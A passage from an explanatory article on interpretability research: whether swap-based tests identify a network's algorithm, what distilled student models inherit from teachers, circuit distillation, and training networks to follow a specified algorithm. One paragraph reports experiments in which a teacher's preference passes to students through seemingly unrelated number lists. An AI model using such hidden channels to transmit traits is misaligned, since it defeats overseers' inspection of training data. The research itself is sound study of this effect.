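- at every layer, some activations would lead to each possible answer;
- the network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network does the task correctly.

The researchers proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in principle, though language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens in practice.

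The proof works by hiding a lookup table in the map. Suppose every addition problem has a number, with 157 + 248 as number 17 and 121 + 312, which has no carries, as number 42. A map can re-describe the activations so that each coordinate identifies the problem by itself. The first problem becomes (17, 17, 17, …) and the second (42, 42, 42, …). The first coordinate can then stand for the carry into the tens, because anyone can "read" the carry from it by looking up the problem and working out the sum.

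Swapping that coordinate from the second problem into the first gives (42, 17, 17, …). No ordinary problem has a mixed code like this, so the map can still pair it with any unused activations. The code identifies both problems, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap. For column addition, that answer is 395, so the map pairs the code with activations that make the network answer 395. For the lookahead method, the map pairs it with activations that give 495. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and slightly different activations give the same answer, so every mixed code can have its own. Without a swap, the network runs as usual and gets the right answer. The full proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare neurons to preserve the earlier values.

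The same network therefore passes perfectly for both algorithms, and the swaps reveal nothing about which one it uses.

This is close to the example of the stone that adds, except that it passes the counterfactual test. It fails Chalmers's other requirement, for separate physical parts, because each coordinate can mix all the neurons in a layer. But requiring separate neurons would also rule out the trained network that needed a rotation. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's and Searle's claim in that it doesn't cover a stone, which neither keeps its inputs distinct nor produces the right answers.

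### Perfect scores on random networks

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that researchers would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with several layers. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights.

They then tested language models, using four sizes of Pythia with 31 million to 410 million weights, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models, which had not been trained.

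Because the test checks only the answers given after a swap, a model can score perfectly here even if it cannot do the task. As in the proof, a swap can produce activations that no ordinary sentence would produce, and training the map selects the ones that make the model write the right name.

### What a linear map assumes

Restricting the map to linear functions, such as rotations, makes the test informative again because a linear map cannot encode an arbitrary lookup table. In the 410-million-weight Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance as it learned the task, whereas an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the beginning.

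Restricting the search to linear representations assumes that each variable has its own directions in activation space, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The search would miss carries that a student stored in some other way.

There are some reasons to assume that models store variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that information a linear map can extract is also likely to be easy for later parts of the system to use. They knew of no variable that a pretrained language model stored non-linearly and used in its computation. But they also point out that research on language models has generally assumed linear storage, so it was unlikely to find a counterexample. Small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, provide one. When trained to repeat sequences, some of these networks stored each symbol as a direction and its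 position as a magnitude, so the same direction could hold several copies of a symbol at different scales.

Even a successful linear search can mislead, since parasite features arise with linear maps too.

### Preferring the simplest account

Instead of requiring linear maps, researchers could penalise complicated ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in the model's training, so a good match required less complexity as the model learned. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier and never settled it.

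One could also prefer the simplest algorithm or circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

Mistakes also make it harder to identify a network's algorithm. A student might do column addition perfectly except that it never carries from 7 + 8. It could be doing column addition with a fault, or correctly following a slightly different rule. The second description fits its behaviour exactly, so by the strict definition that is the algorithm it implements. Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that calling the missing carry an error means preferring a simpler but less accurate account. They suggest that simpler accounts may predict more in the long run. Trainers have another reason to prefer the simpler account, because they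 chose column addition as the goal and want to know where the student departs from it.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A lookup table cannot handle an input that isn't in it, so a natural requirement is that the map work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach these questions.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this. When they used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on a randomly initialised model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. They also tried to match the pair-comparing network to an algorithm that stores the first input for later. With 1.28 million training swaps, the map's accuracy stayed at or below 55% even on those swaps. With only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on its training swaps, which looks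 like memorisation.

Whether a map passes a test on new inputs can depend on what is new about them. The maps for random models succeeded on sentences they had never seen, and failed only when the names were new as well. Random new sums might likewise be too easy a test of a carry. A researcher could instead train the map without any sums that have a 7 in the units column, then test it on those sums.

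This requirement rules out maps that memorise, but other ambiguities remain. The search through the XOR networks covered all four input combinations, so there were no new inputs on which to test generalisation. A false carry of the kind found in Llama could also work on new sums, because it relies on a direction that does separate sums with a carry from sums without one.

### Combining several tests

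An explanation is more credible if it passes several tests, because different tests have different weaknesses. The false carry in Llama, for example, passed the swap test but failed the ablation.

Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, for example by showing that removing them makes no difference. This requirement would count against a circuit that computes XOR when run alone if the full network relies on different neurons. They also point to a framework based on neuroscience, in which researchers test an explanation at several levels and try to make it fail.

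This proposal is the most useful in practice, but nobody has proved that any set of tests leaves only one explanation. If a network contains two working copies of an algorithm, or runs two algorithms side by side, the tests should leave more than one.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps an explanation of a network doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or helps people control it, so the Clock and Pizza descriptions of modular addition could both be useful.

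How well this works depends on which predictions people need. Column addition and the lookahead method give the same answers to sums of any length, so someone who only wants correct sums can accept both. But a trainer who accepted both column addition and a rule that drops a carry after it has passed through ten columns would have no reliable prediction for longer numbers. Someone who wants to repair a carry inside the network also needs to distinguish column addition from the lookahead method, because the same change can lead to different answers depending on the method.

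## What a student inherits from a teacher

If a teacher model already adds numbers by carrying digits, trainers might hope that a student trained to match it will learn to do the same. They would not first have to write down the algorithm or find it inside the teacher. They can train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, its written reasoning or its activations, and each provides different information about how the teacher works.

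### What the distillation loss controls

Trainers often soften the probabilities that standard distillation compares and add a term for the correct answer, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\sigma(z_s)\big) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\sigma(z_t/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z_s/T)\big).$$

Here $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the teacher's and student's logits, $\sigma$ turns logits into probabilities, and $H$ measures how badly the student predicts the correct answer $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts, and the temperature $T$ controls the softening. If the teacher's logits on 27 + 64 are 8 for 91 and 5 for 81, and we ignore all other answers, the probabilities are 95% and 5% at $T = 1$. At $T = 4$ they are 68% and 32%, so the teacher's second choice has more influence on the student's training.

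Both terms depend only on the student's outputs on the distillation data. If a teacher labels every two-digit sum by column addition and gives each answer a probability of 1, a student that uses the simplified carry rule can still reach a loss of zero, which leaves no gradient to change the rule.

Adding three-digit sums to the training data would change this student. It would not change a student that uses the lookahead method, because that method gives the same answers as column addition for numbers of any length. Training on the teacher's softened probabilities could distinguish lookahead from column addition only if the teacher's uncertainty depended on which method it uses to add.

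### Students prefer the easy cue

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu and colleagues tested whether students rely on the same features of the input as their teachers. They describe each image by a list of underlying properties $z$, such as an object's shape and its background, from which a process $g$ produces the image. A network $f$ uses the set of properties $I$ as its mechanism on that image if

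$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I.$$

Changing anything outside the set leaves the output the same. For example, a network that recognises cows by their shape should give the same answer when someone replaces the meadow behind them with a beach.

A lookup table and column addition are the same mechanism under this definition, because both depend on every digit. The test can detect when a student uses different features from its teacher, but it cannot show that the student has copied an algorithm.

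In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, the images had up to three cues to the correct label. Each image joined a photograph to a picture of clothing, and the photograph could contain a box of random pixels whose position indicated the label. Any combination of cues could predict the label, so there were seven kinds of dataset. They trained teachers on each kind and distilled each teacher on all seven, which made 49 combinations. They then changed the cues at test time to see which ones the students used.

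When the box predicted the label in both datasets, students learned to use it almost perfectly, at the expense of learning from the photographs. The teachers had the same bias, but the students did not necessarily inherit it, because students also learned cues that their teachers had never used. A teacher that relies on the box will label the images correctly, and if the clothing agrees with the box in the distillation data, the student can learn to use the clothing instead.

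A second experiment used strings of 0s and 1s. The hard rule was to find the group of digits that a control digit pointed to, then say whether it contained an odd or even number of 1s. The teacher had learned only this rule. In some of the distillation examples, a pair of digits also gave the answer and was easier to use. Students took longer to learn the hard rule as the share of these examples rose. When the easy cue worked in every example, they never learned the rule, even though their teacher had, because the teacher's outputs fit both the rule and the cue.

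Wu and colleagues then tried adding terms to the loss that reveal more about the teacher. Jacobian matching adds the penalty

$$\big\| J_s(x) - J_t(x) \big\|_2^2,$$

where $J(x)$ lists how much each output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. If the teacher ignores the box, its outputs barely respond to those pixels, and the penalty discourages the student from responding to them. This sped up learning of the hard rule, provided that some examples lacked the easy cue. With the images, the effect was subtle.

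Contrastive distillation works on the activations just before the output. It trains the student so that a small extra network can tell which teacher and student activations came from the same image. The method brought the students' outputs closest to the teacher's and strongly suppressed the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. It also reduced accuracy by around 40%, though longer training might have recovered some of that. Wu and colleagues caution that the effects of both methods vary with the data.

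### How much gets through

A distilled student often scores better than one trained on correct answers alone, which looks like evidence that it learned something from the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested this in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* with over 4,000 image, sound and text models. In most of the experiments, the student had the same design and starting weights as its teacher, so it could in principle have become an exact copy.

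One group of control students learned from a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability, and these students often improved the most in accuracy and loss. The distillation loss can therefore help a student merely by discouraging overconfidence, so a better score does not show that the student learned anything from the teacher.

To measure what students inherited from their teacher, Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the outputs of distilled students and controls with the teacher's on new inputs. Distilled students often resembled the teacher more than the controls did, but usually only slightly, and not on every dataset. Raising the temperature reduced the resemblance. Where the resemblance was substantial, it was strongest on the teacher's mistakes.

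Some of that asymmetry is expected. Suppose a control student agrees with the teacher on 97% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Distillation can raise the first figure by at most 3 percentage points and the second by as many as 60. Shared mistakes are still better evidence of inheritance, because two networks can both give right answers without having anything else in common.

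A teacher's good habits seem harder to pass on. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) used teachers trained to ignore shortcuts, including those that the HANS sentences expose. The students generally agreed with their teachers on ordinary test data but often diverged on hard cases, where many relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. A bigger teacher did not reliably help, and robustness transferred best between models of similar size. Starting the student from the teacher's weights also helped.

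Other studies find that students inherit more from their teachers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) examines which combinations of inputs jointly affect a model's output, and finds that distilled students share more of the teacher's most important combinations than undistilled students do. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) finds that image classifiers closely mimic their teacher's use of features. These results are compatible with the others because a student can become more like its teacher on average and still take a shortcut wherever the data allow one. Both papers measure which features a student uses, but not what it does with them.

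A student trained to match a teacher's outputs can even acquire traits that the data do not appear to contain. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher that preferred a particular animal wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on those lists acquired the preference. Their explanation is that if the student and teacher start with the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

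*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference even when the two are different models, but the effect is much weaker. When the teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and the order of pretraining data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase among them of 0.8 points.

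A preference is much simpler than an algorithm. In the Pythia models, lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared still transferred 40–92% of the preference. But the difference between same-model and cross-model students suggests that a student's starting weights affect what it inherits, as Cheng and colleagues also found. Mason-Williams and colleagues saw little transfer despite shared starting weights, perhaps because training from scratch had moved their teachers' weights far from that starting point.

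### Inside a distilled model

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the circuits of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, and DistilGPT2, its six-layer student. Both models had to continue number sequences embedded in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers measured how strongly each model favored the correct next number over the last number in the text. They kept a component in the circuit if ablating it removed at least 20% of that preference.

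DistilGPT2 has three attention heads that perform the same functions as heads in GPT-2. One detects the numbers, another copies them to the last position, and the third attends to the latest number so that the model can compute the next one. GPT-2 computes the next number in two MLP layers, while DistilGPT2 uses one layer whose activations resemble those of both.

The student has no counterpart to a GPT-2 head that detects repeated items, although ablating that head reduces GPT-2's preference for the right number by 28%. It also lacks an MLP layer that pushes GPT-2 towards repeating the last number, and is better without it.

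The student depends much more on each surviving part:

| Ablated heads | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Copy them to the last position | −42% | −73% |
| Find the successor | −35% | −78% |

Haskins and Adams repeated the comparison with a BERT model and its student, and with Llama-3.1-8B and a student half its size. On average across all components, ablating one did about four times as much damage in DistilGPT2 as in GPT-2, and 2.6–2.7 times as much in the other students as in their teachers. Haskins and Adams attribute this to the students' smaller size, which leaves less room for backup components. Testing equally small models trained without a teacher would show whether distillation makes the damage worse.

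The surviving heads are weaker evidence than they seem that the student learned them from the teacher's outputs. Each of the three has the same number within its layer in both models (4, 11 and 1). With 12 heads per layer, all three would match by chance about once in 1,700 times. They probably match because DistilGPT2 started with copies of some of GPT-2's layers, as the related model DistilBERT did with BERT's. The Llama student certainly started with its teacher's layers, because its developers made it by deleting some of them and training the rest. Distillation may therefore have only preserved components that the students already had.

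To avoid tracing every circuit by hand, Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score. They pair each teacher component with the student component whose activations are most similar and calculate

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\big(1-|t_i-s_i|\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $r_i$ is the similarity of the two components in pair $i$, and $t_i$ and $s_i$ are their importance to the teacher and the student on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 score 0.95 on number sequences. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which was not its student, score 0.77.

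A student can have a high alignment score with its teacher and still be unable to do the task. In one test, the models complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives something to. GPT-2 gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John", while DistilGPT2 gives "John" a slightly higher probability, yet their alignment score is 0.92. Most components probably matter little to either model, and the formula counts that as agreement, which can hide a difference in the few components that the task depends on.

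### Copying written reasoning

Many developers now distil a reasoning model by having it write out solutions and training a smaller model to imitate the text. These solutions give the student far more information than final answers do. If the teacher writes out the carries in an arithmetic problem, the student learns to write them too. But the loss only rewards predicting the teacher's next token, so it does not ensure that the student uses what it writes to reach its answer.

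Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) named their study of what a student model inherits from its teacher, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, after two Chinese idioms. In the first, a man tries to copy how the people of Handan walk and forgets his own walk. The second describes a student who surpasses the teacher. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with six student models, both before and after they were distilled on its written reasoning. The test problems included arithmetic, logic and everyday inferences, and people had solved the same problems under timed conditions.

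DeepSeek-R1 tends to write more on problems that take people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. For the students, the correlation fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after it. Their average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, though accuracy on written-out sums such as "42 − 86" hardly changed, going from 97.8% to 98.2%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the teacher's long-winded style without learning when a problem needs more work.

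One suggested explanation is that the two kinds of model learn differently. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on problems with checkable answers, so long reasoning was rewarded only when it led to correct answers. A student trained by imitation learns to reproduce the teacher's text, and that training gives filler phrases the same weight as crucial steps.

They also claim that distillation multiplies the length of a model's working by about 2.4 regardless of the problem, but this conflicts with their main result. They calculated the correlations on logarithms, and multiplying every length by the same number leaves such a correlation unchanged. For the correlation to fall from 0.53 to 0.34, the working must have grown much more on some problems than on others. The figure of 2.4 comes from comparing six pairs of models on their average number of tokens per correct answer, so it is weak evidence about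 individual problems.

The length of a student's working is also only an indirect measure of how the student reaches its answers. A student that did column addition flawlessly would write about the same amount for any two-digit sum, even one that people find hard. Still, the study shows that a student can imitate a teacher's working closely enough to gain accuracy while distributing its effort quite differently.

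In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the reasoning that students imitate. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, write many solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on the solutions with right answers, those with wrong answers, or solutions written by people, and recorded each model's best test accuracy.

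On MATH, the two-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 17% with the human solutions, 23% with the right-answer solutions and 19% with the wrong-answer ones. On the easier GSM8K problems, it scored 40% with wrong-answer solutions, 38% with right-answer solutions and 29% with human solutions. Right answers mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model scored 36% there with right-answer solutions and 16% with wrong-answer ones.

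Style is part of the explanation. The human solutions were harder for the student to predict from the start, and having the larger model paraphrase them raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20%. The other part is that a wrong final answer often follows mostly sound reasoning. Six of the ten wrong-answer solutions the researchers read had only minor problems.

The students did need some good steps. When Chandra and colleagues replaced a quarter of the right-answer solutions with ones containing invented formulas and false lemmas, accuracy fell from 23% to 18%. When they replaced all of them, it fell to 8%, below the 12% the model scored with no extra training.

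Four of ten solutions from the larger model that reached the right answer were fundamentally flawed. When counting the ways to choose four courses, for example, the model counted some choices twice but still reached the correct total of 9. A student trained on solutions with correct final answers therefore learns to imitate some invalid reasoning. Process supervision could in principle filter out that reasoning, but even valid solutions would teach the student only what to write.

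### Matching circuits

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained students to match part of the teacher's internal computation as well as its answers. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. The main task was entity tracking, in which a model reads where several objects are and then says what is in a particular box. Earlier researchers had found the attention heads that do this in Llama models and noticed that training on arithmetic strengthens them, so Wadhwa and colleagues first trained the teacher on arithmetic problems.

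The first step is to decide which student head should imitate which teacher head. Let $P_s$ be the student's accuracy, $P_s(h_s)$ its accuracy with head $h_s$ ablated, and $P_t(h_t)$ the teacher's accuracy with head $h_t$ ablated. The researchers define the heads' effects as

$$\Delta_s(h_s) = P_s - P_s(h_s), \qquad \Delta_t(h_t) = P_s - P_t(h_t),$$

and pair each student head with the teacher head whose effect is closest.

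The method measures both effects from the student's accuracy, $P_s$, which cancels when they are compared. It therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. The teacher starts at 0.85 and the larger student at 0.72, so a student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, to 0.70, would match a teacher head whose removal lowers it by 15. The method doesn't check whether the two heads perform the same function.

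The next step is to make the paired heads' activations more alike. Their raw numbers are not comparable, because each model stores information in its own way. The researchers instead use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inputs that each head treats as similar. For a batch of inputs, let $K_{ij}$ be the product of the student head's activations on inputs $i$ and $j$, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the teacher head. Then

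$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}},$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The result is 1 if the two heads group the inputs identically and 0 if their groupings are unrelated. For example, two heads that both store only a carry would score 1 even if they stored it in different directions and on different scales.

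The full loss adds the mismatch of every pair to the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

Training adjusts only the student's circuit heads, about 11–15% of its attention heads. The accuracies on entity tracking were:

| Training | 1B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|
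| None | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Teacher's probabilities, all weights | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| The same, plus randomly matched heads | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus whole-layer matching | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus heads matched by ablation | 0.77 | 0.82 |

With every other attention head ablated, the 3B student's circuit scored 0.79, close to the teacher's 0.81.

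Random matching left the students worse than they were before training, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.63 partly reflects the harm of a bad match. Whole-layer matching is the fairer comparison. It makes the combined output of each layer's attention heads more like the teacher's, without pairing individual heads. Pairing heads gave 0.82 and whole-layer matching gave 0.79, a statistically significant difference that suggests the pairing is useful despite being crude.

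The method also raised the 3B student's score on questions about what a character in a story believes, from 0.58 to 0.65, compared with 0.63 for ordinary distillation. The method's advantage over whole-layer matching was not significant.

A teacher may not have been necessary for these scores. When Wadhwa and colleagues trained the students directly on the teacher's arithmetic data, the students scored 0.77 and 0.83 on entity tracking, as good as with circuit distillation. But circuit distillation placed more of the ability in the chosen heads. With only those heads active, the 3B student scored 0.79 after circuit distillation and 0.75 after direct training.

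### Did the circuit transfer?

Since higher accuracy could have other causes, Wadhwa and colleagues also examined the 1B student's attention heads on new entity-tracking prompts. The average CKA of the matched heads had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. This shows that the training worked on new prompts, but the student had been trained directly to increase CKA.

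The other two checks measured things that the loss did not directly reward. In the teacher, certain heads attend to the object in the box that the question asks about. The three student heads matched to the clearest examples of these heads gave that object 37% of their attention before training, 44% after training on answers alone, and 56% after circuit distillation.

The researchers also used a form of activation patching to measure how much each head contributes to the right answer. If the circuit has transferred, the student's most important heads should be those matched to the teacher's most important heads. The rank correlation between the contributions of matched student and teacher heads was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers and 0.55 after circuit distillation.

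This is the best evidence in the study that the student inherited some of the teacher's organisation, but it falls far short of showing that the two use the same algorithm. With 34 pairs of heads, the 95% range around 0.55 is roughly 0.26 to 0.75, so even the improvement over ordinary training is uncertain. The test covered only the last stage of the circuit, where the model retrieves the object, and not the earlier heads that determine where it looks.

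Even a perfect match between the student's and teacher's activations would not show that they use the same algorithm. Column addition and the lookahead method produce the same carries, so heads that store those carries would have a CKA of 1 even if the two models used different methods. A stronger test would be to run an interchange intervention on both models that changes one carry and checks the next.

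Circuit distillation also requires trainers to have access to the teacher's activations and to know already which of its components do the task. The student must have a weak version of the skill, because otherwise ablating its heads reveals no effects to match with the teacher's. Wadhwa and colleagues did not try to transfer an arithmetic circuit. In many language models, the known circuit for addition is a collection of heuristics, so a perfect transfer would give the student the same heuristics.

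### Activations that the student can use

A student may also be unable to use activations that resemble its teacher's. In *OPMD*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a teacher's activations into a student partway through its computation on competition mathematics problems. When they used a map trained to make the teacher's activations numerically close to the student's own, the student's writing could break down. A map trained instead to improve the student's output raised the student's accuracy substantially.

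Their method, on-policy mechanism distillation, builds on this result. At a chosen layer, it adds a translated version of the teacher's activations $h_T$ to the student's activations $h_S$:

$$\tilde h = h_S + P(h_T).$$

Training first adjusts only the translation $P$, until the combined system's output probabilities resemble the teacher's. The student then trains on text it writes itself, learning to produce the activations $\tilde h$ without the teacher. It therefore trains on the kinds of situation it will meet, including those that follow its own mistakes.

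With a strong mathematics model as the teacher, the new method raised the score of a student with 1.7 billion weights from 14.5% to 40.2% on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Training the student to match the teacher's output probabilities on the student's own text gave 33.1%. The advantage was smaller for a different student, which scored 41.4% with the new method and 38.8% with output matching, and another method gave that student a better score on both of the harder tests. Each method updated the student the same number of times, but the new method also had an extra stage to train the translation.

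Despite its name, the method does not require the student to follow the teacher's steps. Training selects the translation by its effect on the output, so the translation could pass on only the teacher's conclusion at that point in the problem, which the student might learn to reach in its own way. In column addition, for example, the student might learn to produce the 4 in 157 + 248 = 405 without representing either carry.

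Shi and colleagues found changes in how the student approaches problems. In one case study, they gave the student only the changes that training had made to the middle layers. The resulting model's preferences among solution methods moved closer to those of the fully trained student, but its accuracy remained well below that student's.

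## Training a network to follow a specified algorithm

A student trained to match a teacher can at best learn to add the way the teacher does, and nobody has fully worked out how most language models add. Trainers who can write down the procedure they want do not need a teacher. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) took the swap test researchers use on finished networks and made it part of training.

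### Interchange intervention training

Trainers start by choosing a place in the network for each variable of the algorithm. For column addition, they might reserve 16 activations in a middle layer for the carry into the tens. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}=\sum_{(b,s)}\mathrm{Loss}\big(A_{s\to b},\,N_{s\to b}\big),$$

where $A_{s\to b}$ is the algorithm's answer to problem $b$ with the carry from problem $s$, and $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's output for $b$ with the reserved activations from $s$.

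Suppose $b$ is 157 + 248 and $s$ is 121 + 312, which has no carries. One training step goes like this:

1. The algorithm adds 157 and 248 with a carry of 0 into the tens, which gives 395.
2. The network processes 121 + 312, and the trainers save the 16 reserved activations.
3. The network processes 157 + 248 with the saved activations in place of its own. Early in training it might still answer 405.
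4. The loss measures how far the network is from answering 395, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The adjustment changes weights in the layers before and after the swap. Later layers learn to take the carry from the reserved activations. Training pushes earlier layers to store "no carry" in those activations when the network runs on 121 + 312, and not to pass on a carry by another route when it runs on 157 + 248. Trainers can add the ordinary loss on answers so that the network still gives 405 for 157 + 248 when no activations are swapped.

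The training problems need to include some where the two methods give different answers. After this swap, lookahead would give 495, so a target of 395 favours column addition. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 gives 81 under both methods, so training only on sums like that could not favour either.

Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example of a network that answers perfectly and still fails the swaps. It has to say "true" only if two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. It has two neurons, each meant to hold one input,

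$$h_1 = 0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2,$$

and it says "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1. All four possible inputs give the right answer. But each neuron gets a little help from the other's input. If $h_1$ comes from the input 1, 0 and $h_2$ from the input 0, 1, the total is only 0.95 and the network says "false", although both neurons should now mean "true". It fails six of the 32 possible swaps. A single training update raised the main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly lowered the threshold, after which the network passed all 32.

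### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss is a sum of terms that are never negative, so if it is zero, every term is zero. If a term can be zero only when the two answers agree, then the network and the algorithm agree after every swap. The trainers also fixed the location of the variable in advance, so this agreement can't come from a flexible alignment map instead of the network.

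The guarantee requires covering every pair of problems, and the million sums of two numbers below 1,000 form $10^{12}$ pairs. Trainers therefore sample pairs, and in practice the loss does not reach zero. The basic version also covers only one variable at a time and does not constrain how the network computes the carry from the digits.

A network trained this way is only as good as the algorithm its trainers wrote down. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used the method to predict blood sugar after breakfast in simulated diabetes patients. Swap training reduced the errors at every interval from 30 minutes to two hours. But they warn that the method will build in a mistaken causal model as readily as a correct one, and they had deleted terms from the simulator's equations to remove two loops. Because the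 method imposes an algorithm on the network, successfully training one network to carry doesn't show whether other networks do.

### Results on the original tasks

In the first task, a network saw four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the others to report: the top right for 0–3, the bottom left for 4–6 and the bottom right for 7–9. Training never included certain digits in certain places, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. On test images with a different mix of digits, the results were:

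| Training | Correct answers | Correct after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Answers and probes | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Answers and recombined images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within one position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, plus probes | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The probes had to read each digit from its own part of the network, and training adjusted the network to make the digits easier to read. The probes alone did not help, so making a value easy to read did not make the network use it on new images.

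Swapping was not enough either unless it moved digits between positions. The training images never had a 2 at the top right, but copying a 2 from the top-left part of the network to the top-right part creates much the same state as such an image would. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from training on more combinations of digit and position, which would also explain why recombining the images themselves did nearly as well.

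The second task was to follow commands on a grid, such as walking to a yellow square, when no training command had combined "yellow" with "square". Swap training raised accuracy from 56% to 74% on new colour combinations and from 42% to 66% on new size combinations. When the target lay in a new direction, it raised accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%, or to 15% when combined with probes.

The third task provides the best evidence that the method changes the mechanism. A BERT model had to decide whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. When trained on extra examples made by recombining phrases, the model answered perfectly but had very low accuracy after swaps. Swap training produced nearly 100% accuracy with and without swaps when the trainers placed the variable in layer 6 or later. Both methods taught the model to answer correctly, but only swap training put the specified variable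 where the trainers wanted it.

### Closing the side routes

Swap training never swaps the parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so those parts can still affect the answer. In an adding network, for example, one spare attention head could add 10 whenever the units carry, while another subtracts 10. They would cancel out in every swap of the part assigned to the carry, but swapping either head alone would change the answer.

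Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore added a penalty for such effects:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{(b,s)}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\,N^{\text{spare}}_{s\to b}\big).$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct answer to $b$, and $N^{\text{spare}}_{s\to b}$ is the network's output after a spare component takes its activations from $s$. If a spare head gets its activations from 121 + 312 while the network is adding 157 and 248, the answer should still be 405.

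They used this strict version to make networks with known algorithms, on which researchers can test their methods. Such networks are useful because even well-studied circuits in ordinary models may be wrong. When Gupta and colleagues checked a widely used circuit in GPT-2, some components outside it affected the answer more than some components inside it.

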